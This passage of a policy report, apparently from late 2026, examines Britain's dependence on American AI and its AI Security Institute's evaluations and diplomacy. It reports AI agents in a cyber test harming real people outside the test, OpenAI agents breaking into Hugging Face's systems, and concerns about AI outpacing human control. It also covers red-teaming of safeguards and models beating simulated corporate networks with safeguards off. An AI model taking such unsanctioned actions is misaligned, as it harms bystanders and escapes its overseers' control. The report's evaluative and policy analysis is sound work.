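Britain's access is most secure when a British body controls the weights, though American law might still apply to them. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", which suggests that the June order was meant to cover any copies already abroad. The Ministry of Defence could have ignored the order in an emergency, but a British contractor with American customers might have been afraid to, since it could face penalties in the United States.

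An open-weight model avoids most of this problem, because American export rules generally don't cover what a developer has already published. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the situation with the 1990s, when the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed once the software was freely available everywhere. It notes that frontier models are different, because companies deliver them as a service and they usually need a data centre to run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A ministry can run one on its own machines without sending data to China, but it would still have to check the model for hidden weaknesses.

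Contracts help most with ordinary disputes. A customer can negotiate notice before a model's retirement, a right to compensation, and help with moving to another supplier. These terms can't compel a supplier to break American law, so Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review clauses on export control, suspension and events beyond either side's control. A ministry could at least insist on a refund and immediate access to the supplier's next-best permitted model.

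None of these protections depends on Britain being free to train a frontier model. That freedom would be useless in a cut-off of 18 days but would matter in one lasting years, so a promise to give it up should lapse if Britain lost access to American AI.

All the fallbacks depend on Britain owning enough chips before any trouble begins. Chips already in the country would keep working after an export ban, but newer ones would stop arriving, and spare parts and technical support might stop too. In November the government signed a statement of intent with Norway that covers computing capacity (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Norwegian sites would give Britain a second location, though their chips would probably also be American. Fractile's British-designed chips could eventually reduce Britain's dependence on American chips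 for running models, but a foreign factory would have to make them because no British factory can produce the most advanced chips.

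## Does skill in testing AI give Britain leverage without frontier models?

Britain cannot build the models it depends on, but it can find out what they do earlier than almost any other government. Developers let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models before release, though no law requires it. This gives ministers early warning of dangerous abilities and some influence over how other countries check AI, but much less leverage, because Britain has little to withhold that Washington or OpenAI would badly miss.

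### Staff, money and the American counterpart

The government founded AISI in November 2023 to research the risks of advanced AI. AISI can't license a model or block its release. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it had "over a hundred" technical staff. They earn less than they could in industry. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, a small fraction of the average cost of OpenAI's British staff.

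The Associated Press (2026) puts AISI's budget at about $80 million (£60 million) a year, eight times the $10 million its American counterpart gets. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, but AISI's budget is under a quarter of what OpenAI spent on its British staff in 2025. The £120 million from the October Budget would raise AISI's annual funding by about two-thirds if spread over three years.

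The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its duties stayed much the same. It tests models, works with industry on voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

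### How AISI tests a model

AISI tests models before release by voluntary agreement, usually under a memorandum that it or its parent department has signed with the developer. The company chooses which model AISI can test, when, and with which safeguards switched on. AISI normally uses the model through the company's servers and does not hold the weights.

To test whether models can carry out cyber attacks, AISI began with "capture the flag" exercises, short puzzles in which the model has to break into one system or program. These are easy to score but unrealistic, because they are too simple and rarely include anyone defending the system (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many computers, several operating systems and some defensive tools.

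The model gets a computer inside the range, a set of hacking tools and a goal, and then works without human help. Testers repeat the test several times because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. They also run older models through the same test to measure the change between models.

AISI separately tests how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to misuse it. It reports weaknesses privately so the developer can fix them, and later publishes some results without the details an attacker would want. The public may wait months for these results. AISI's newest results for GPT-6 Astra appeared almost three months after OpenAI released the model.

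The tests carry risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designed its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies had similar accidents this year, and AISI was open about its own, but developers can now reasonably ask how AISI would contain a model whose safeguards are off.

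### What the tests have found

AISI's best-known range until this month was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

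OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of these long simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that it succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. It also took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI thought a human expert might need 12 hours.

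AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could exploit poorly protected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. The American company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model started without a login and had to take administrative control of the research area.

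AISI published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The difference between the two Astra models and their predecessor is clear without a statistical test. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected that no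 model released in 2026 would solve the range.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is only partly fair, because although better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have helped the models, the test conditions also favoured them. OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI plans a new version that tests attackers starting outside the network separately from those already inside.

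Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be safer than many real ones.

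AISI has also measured how quickly these abilities spread to models anyone can download. It reports that on cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The comparison doesn't show whether open models will keep up with more recent jumps in ability, but Haigh expects some open models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. This may be AISI's most useful finding for a country considering giving up frontier AI, because it suggests how long frontier developers' lead in cyber attack might last.

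### Who needs AISI?

Testing gives Britain leverage only if somebody else would lose by going without it. Developers are the most likely to lose, because a company isn't impartial when it vouches for its own model. They seem to value AISI. OpenAI gave it versions of Astra without cyber safeguards, which it would be unlikely to give to a body it didn't trust. techUK lobbied for AISI's extra funding before the Budget.

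AISI's findings have also changed products. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a serious flaw. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports the British government's claim that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

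These changes made products safer without much burden on the companies. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of something AISI found, though a private delay is possible because both sides keep most of their discussions confidential. Britain gets early knowledge, and the company gets free expert help and some credibility. If AISI refused to test the next Astra, OpenAI could still release it.

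Other governments might need Britain's testing skill more than AI companies do. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Few have comparable funding or can turn a result into advice as quickly. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to review any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix known weaknesses within hours. A government without testers would have had to rely on the developer's account or wait for Britain's.

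AISI publishes much of what it learns and gives away its tools. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. This is the best evidence that foreign organisations rely on British work, but it gives Britain no leverage over them, because anyone can copy the software and keep using it whatever AISI does.

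Inspect could still influence how others test AI. A laboratory that builds its tests in Inspect tends to measure things the way AISI chose, and people trained on it can move easily into British testing companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to make Inspect the industry standard and to set requirements for companies that test AI in critical infrastructure, with an existing accreditation body certifying those companies. The British AI assurance industry, which checks that AI systems work as claimed, supports about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Several of its firms are older than AISI, so AISI can't take credit for all of them. The government has said the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right help, but that would take extraordinary growth.

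AISI's role in standards is newer. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that on 12 October AISI published technical guidance on weaknesses in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. Narayan said the same day that AISI would take a "significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. It is too early to tell whether developers will follow the guidance, and they are not obliged to. The guidance would matter far more under a treaty that required tests before release, because somebody would have to decide what counted as a pass.

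### Could they manage without it?

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI. An American official's explanation began "Because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The request was enough to override the trust AISI had spent three years earning from the companies.

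Washington reversed itself 17 days after the request became public, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A defender of AISI could cite this as evidence of leverage, and the American government presumably saw some benefit in British testing, or at least little harm. But Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. The reversal looks like a favour to an ally, and nothing public suggests that Washington needed AISI's results.

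Parliament could make access compulsory, and Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A British law could cover models that companies sell in Britain, but it would not have covered Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to American organisations. A strict law might also lead developers to delay releasing their best models in Britain.

AISI has a better fallback in open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a tester denied access to a closed model could learn roughly what that model can do by testing an open one about half a year later. This would be useful for planning but too late for defence, since an attacker might already have the closed model.

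Developers could also hire AISI's staff. Few civil servants can keep turning down offers of many times their salary. AISI has kept recruiting so far, partly because its staff get early access to several companies' models at once, which no single developer can match. The government could afford to pay somewhat more. An extra £145,000 each for a hundred experts would cost £14.5 million a year before employer taxes and pensions, well within the £120 million in the Budget. The companies could easily outbid that, but people who join AISI out of concern about AI might not leave for the highest offer. Losing access to the models would be more likely to drive them away than low pay.

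The American centre is a rival to AISI as well as a partner. It is too small to replace AISI this year, but bringing it level would cost Washington only about $70 million a year, roughly a tenth of a mid-range estimate for the Astra training run. Hiring skilled testers would take longer than providing the money. Companies may also care more about satisfying American testers, whoever they are, because Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and AISI can't protect companies from an order like that.

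AISI's advantage would be its independence from Washington. A European or Chinese official might discount the American centre's findings because the White House has requested informal reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. AISI's results still depend on models that American companies choose to lend it, and the Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, nobody can use the range to compare companies.

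Lack of computing power is a weaker objection. At the median costs, all 23 successful Zero Energy runs would have cost less than $7,000 together. Some research needs far more computing power, such as training models to study how dangerous behaviour arises, and AISI has guaranteed time on the public supercomputers for that. The capacity to build tests is scarcer. AISI spent five months building a range that a model beat the first time it was used, and the leading developers can each release several models in that time. If every model passes AISI's tests, the results can't show which model is more dangerous.

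Britain would still have reason to pay for AISI even if it brought no leverage. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026) argues that a country which can't check how an AI system behaves doesn't control it, even if the data and computers are at home. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects, and its officials need some basis for rejecting a supplier's claims. Britain also needs fallback models in case one fails, but a ministry that has already tested them can switch much faster.

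### Would renunciation help or hurt AISI?

A promise not to build frontier AI would remove one conflict of interest. The British state tests unreleased American models while owning a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, which may come to compete with their developers. OpenAI might hesitate to share a version of a model without safeguards if it thought lessons from the tests could reach a British laboratory. AISI could address much of this concern with strict confidentiality rules, but a binding promise would be more convincing because Britain would have no frontier laboratory to favour.

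Renunciation would do less to persuade China that AISI is neutral. Britain already has no frontier model of its own, so Chinese officials who distrust AISI must have other reasons. They could point to AISI's reliance on the White House for access, or to the NCSC, which helped with Zero Energy and is part of GCHQ, a close partner of the American NSA. Renunciation would change neither of these. If Britain promised not to build frontier models in exchange for privileged American access, AISI might look less neutral than it does now.

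The effect on AISI's skills depends on how broad the promise is. AISI can test a model without having trained one, as its work on Astra shows, but it needs people who know how frontier models are made. It finds them partly because American companies employ so many researchers in London. A promise binding only British-owned developers would leave those researchers in place, but a broader one would send many of them abroad, and AISI would have to recruit from much further away.

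Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. When South Africa gave up its bombs, the International Atomic Energy Agency added weapons experts from nuclear-armed states to the team that verified this in 1993, because its ordinary inspectors had never worked on a weapon. British testers could bring in specialists from the countries that still built frontier models, but those specialists would be judging their own colleagues' work.

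A broad promise not to build frontier AI might even cover AISI's own work, because when its staff find a weakness and help OpenAI fix it, they are helping to finish a frontier model. The treaty would have to exempt testing, including both reporting weaknesses and helping to fix them.

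## What influence has Britain gained by convening governments since Bletchley?

AISI's test results affect other countries only if their governments act on them, and since 2023 Britain has tried to bring those governments together. It has encouraged several of them to set up testing bodies, and it helped start a scientific report that many of them use. It has not persuaded the United States or China to limit what their companies build. Andy Burnham now wants the G20 to agree common AI safeguards in Manchester in November 2027.

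### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain won its most useful promise from AI companies before the Bletchley summit. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The three executives agreed to give government experts early access to their companies' newest models, according to a feature that the Russian site PulseHub republished in January 2025.

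The companies took time to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models before release. AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun pre-release testing, but Politico reported that April that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. By early 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, some before release.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to little more than further co-operation. On the second day, the leading companies and a smaller group of countries, not including China, backed government testing of new models.

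The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore and Canada soon followed. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which was the toughest rule of the period. He would probably have done so without the summit, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

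### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a shared review of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full report.

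The International AI Safety Report sets out the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support it. Officials in small countries can use it instead of relying on a developer's account, but no government appears to have changed its laws because of it. Bengio told TIME that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. The experts published it anyway, so this part of the Bletchley agenda can continue without American support.

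### What did companies do after Seoul?

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish policies defining the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

This promise is easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration. The American research group METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit prompted at most nine.

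Companies also decide for themselves whether they have kept the promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March about three weeks before publishing any safety details. Google faced no penalty. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

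After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face this summer, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers in a published letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Paris and the change of name

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and left "safety" out of its title. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech.

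Britain also refused to sign. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The complaint was reasonable because the statement was vague, but so was the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. The name and narrower remit suited the new American administration, but they didn't protect Britain when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

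### New Delhi, February 2026

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from India's summit. The declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI and imposed no obligations. Several leading companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

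| Statement | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China signed, and neither required them to do anything difficult. Britain made the same choice as the United States on whether to sign each text.

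### AISI's letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that their main concern for the next year was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds the next. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

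The Russian business site Inc. Russia summarises evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, about twelve times the figure at the start of the year. Neither company has fully automated its research.

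Partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss could carry over into later models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do.

In AISI's cyber tests, the length of task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Annual growth therefore rose from nearly threefold to more than fivefold.

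The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They thought automation might speed up progress considerably in 2027, but that a shortage of chips or training data could slow it. Many of their figures come from the developers' own estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to sound advanced, and AISI can't compel either to let it check the estimates.

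### What Burnham told MPs

On 30 November, Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, the committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyber attack the week before. He said its speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not identified them. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months.

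He then set out four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails.

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI is used for good, in science and medicine for example, and kept away from bad actors.

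The second would be the easiest to turn into a rule, because a treaty could define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. The third needs guaranteed access to models, which AISI doesn't have. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first for much more capable systems, and AISI's letter says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for them. The fourth is mostly an aspiration.

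None of the four calls for a country to give up frontier AI or sets a limit on compute. Read strictly, the first might forbid companies from letting AI build its own successor without people involved, which would restrict the leading laboratories. The government has not said whether it intends that reading.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). He has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI is due to publish draft standards before the Miami summit later this month. The standards will be voluntary and cover monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

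Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, according to Politico reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. That leaves little time if Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, is right to expect detailed talks only in 2027. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks complete standards would take years.

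People involved in preparing the hearing also told Politico that Burnham's team was still working on the principles that weekend. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work. A Labour MP said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

### How have Washington, Beijing and the companies responded?

No official American reply to the compact had been made public by 4 December. In September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Associated Press reported. The Miami summit, which he will host, is not expected to have a separate session on AI, but British officials plan to raise the principles privately there.

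The United States has its own accord, which Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", and Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. The White House set deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of this year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January.

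The accord is voluntary, but it covers much of Burnham's third principle and should take effect almost a year before the Manchester summit. Britain could present the compact as an international version of something American companies already do. Trump might still refuse, since he seems to object less to the checks than to other governments having a say in them.

China's conduct at earlier summits suggests it might sign a broad text. It also has its own forum to promote, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in July 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. Politico's sources expect the United States, China or both to resist any formal agreement to regulate AI.

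The companies are more receptive. In a November essay, Amodei called for risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This goes further than Burnham's principles, which do not cover pace. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI* reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model for safety checks, but the outlet is minor and the article does not suggest that Britain asked for the delay.

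Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Ministers will instead seek international agreement before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Britain will be asking the G20 for rules it has not yet imposed on itself. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

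### Is Britain heard because it has no laboratory to favour?

In September, Burnham presented Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A country with no national champion in frontier AI might seem fairer to the United States and China. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with both countries, but describes its position as delicate.

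The summits give this argument little support. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, and still got China's signature in Paris. India had no frontier developer and attracted more signatories than Britain, but its text was weaker. Whether the host had a laboratory seems to have mattered less than how much it asked of signatories.

Hosting an American laboratory probably helped Britain. Hassabis was one of the three executives Sunak met in 2023 and one of the first two Burnham called last week. AISI's ties to Washington had already given Chinese officials reason to doubt British neutrality, and Burnham gave them another when he announced the AI partnership with the United States in his UN speech. ABC Color put the partnership in its headline, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

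### Can a convenor without frontier AI be ignored?

The US government has ignored Britain when their interests clashed, as it did over Anthropic's models in June. The US gave way over AISI's testing in the autumn, but gave up little by doing so. Trump's rejection of guardrails is harder to overcome, because Burnham is asking him to accept foreign influence over an industry he regards as central to competition with China.

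A British laboratory would probably not have changed his mind. France has Mistral, and the United States still refused to sign in Paris. Washington talks seriously to China, but China has several leading developers and could threaten American interests in ways that Britain, with one laboratory two years behind, could not.

The European Union has gained influence through regulation. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it. The EU owns no more of the frontier than Britain does, but companies comply because they want to sell in a market of 450 million people. Britain is a smaller market, but it could probably impose similar duties at modest cost if it copied the European ones closely.

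Past cases suggest that a convening country has more influence when it has something at stake. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, likens Britain's hoped-for role to Harold Macmillan's between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and to Gordon Brown's in the financial crisis. But Britain had its own nuclear weapons to stop testing when it joined the 1963 test-ban talks, and it regulated one of the world's two main financial centres when Brown hosted the G20 in 2009. The other G20 countries were also losing money in the crisis, so they wanted an agreement. Burnham has taken Brown's G20 as his model, with small working groups that settle principles for each country to apply. Tom Ough of UnHerd argues that Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and adding many more data centres, though British power prices and grid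 queues make these slow to build.

British ideas can still spread where Britain has no leverage. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering rules resembling AISI's approach to vetting models. Britain can influence how governments check AI in this way, but it has no say over what they do with the results.

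If the superpowers refuse the compact, Britain could go ahead with middle powers. One official described the plan to Politico as almost a coalition of the willing, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance this kind of co-operation. Canada did something similar in 1997, when it led work on a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Many of the countries that signed had landmines to destroy, but few middle powers have frontier models, so a compact among them would change little unless they also made its rules a condition of selling AI in their markets.

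Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a full treaty on superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. G20 negotiators will probably decide by March 2027 how much of that is possible. They meet this winter, and Black says these winter meetings usually settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree.

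## What do people in Britain want their government to do?

Few people in Britain are asking ministers to build a rival to GPT-6 Astra. Most advisers, trade bodies and think tanks with a published view want Britain to keep using the best American models without being vulnerable to their suppliers, though they disagree about how to do it. Most of their proposals are compatible with a narrow promise not to train frontier models, but hardly anyone is calling for one.

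MPs complain that the government has not decided how much dependence to accept. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that ministers had "no coherent strategic framework" for technology sovereignty, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). The committee warned that Britain could have its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". The US government had just lifted a 12-day restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, soon after the order against Anthropic. In April Narayan (2026) had written to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, that sovereignty was "complex and multifaceted".

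### More capability at home

The Council for Science and Technology sent its advice to Narayan in July, and the government published it on 19 October. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the council wants a national plan that starts with an overview of what Britain already has. The plan would then develop selected capabilities at home and keep trusted access to leading foreign models. CNA reports that the council also wants trials of AI in national security, health and education, and one person in government to co-ordinate the policy.

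Burnham has partly met that last request. He made Narayan the first AI minister of Cabinet rank on 20 July, and four days later appointed Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to chair an AI taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). But there are now two leads, and Narayan divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department.

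The council's advice is cautious and would be fairly cheap to follow, but it relies on "trusted access" to foreign models, which Britain lost for 18 days in June and cannot secure by itself.

Tim Flagg, chief executive of UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, said before the October Budget that Britain "risks becoming a vassal state", dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. He thinks Britain has the entrepreneurs and researchers to compete but that they are disconnected, and he wants the government to combine its separate AI schemes into one funded strategy. The Budget gave Sovereign AI more money, but UKAI had also asked for a strategy.

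UKAI's members would win many of the contracts from such a strategy, so its warning partly serves their commercial interests. Its proposed remedy also falls short of the problem it warns about. DIGIT reported that the case for home-grown AI at a UKAI roundtable was about "not competing on scale, but delivering innovation". A British company that builds a good hospital scheduling tool on top of an American model, for example, still depends on that model.

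George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told The Guardian that Britain shouldn't depend solely on AI systems "that could be restricted or even switched off" (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Williamson, who used to run the government unit that makes gadgets for the intelligence agencies, accepts that the institute can't match the budgets of the big laboratories. He proposes smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

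Such models would still be available under an American ban, but they would be weakest in cyber defence, where Britain most needs the newest ones. Williamson also needs funding for his institute. Its main funder, the government, had demanded that it change direction, and he has made national resilience its main focus.

### A few things done well

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Turing Institute, argues for choosing carefully what to build. In its April report, CETaS expects future breakthroughs to come from combinations of techniques and specialised models, not from size alone (described in Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). On 18 November it published a roadmap that proposes a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first build in late 2027.

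DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough idea of how much computation such a model might need. Training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI. That is more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but only about 1/200 of the lower estimate for Astra. Britain could therefore build such a model if it promised only not to build frontier AI, but not if it accepted MIRI's cap. A ban on publishing weights would also rule out an open-weight release.

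The plan's weak point is its date of late 2027, because by then anyone will be able to download better open-weight models than today's, perhaps including some as capable as Astra. The British model would have to offer some other advantage, such as data that ministries trust or independence from Chinese developers. Training it would also keep a British team in practice.

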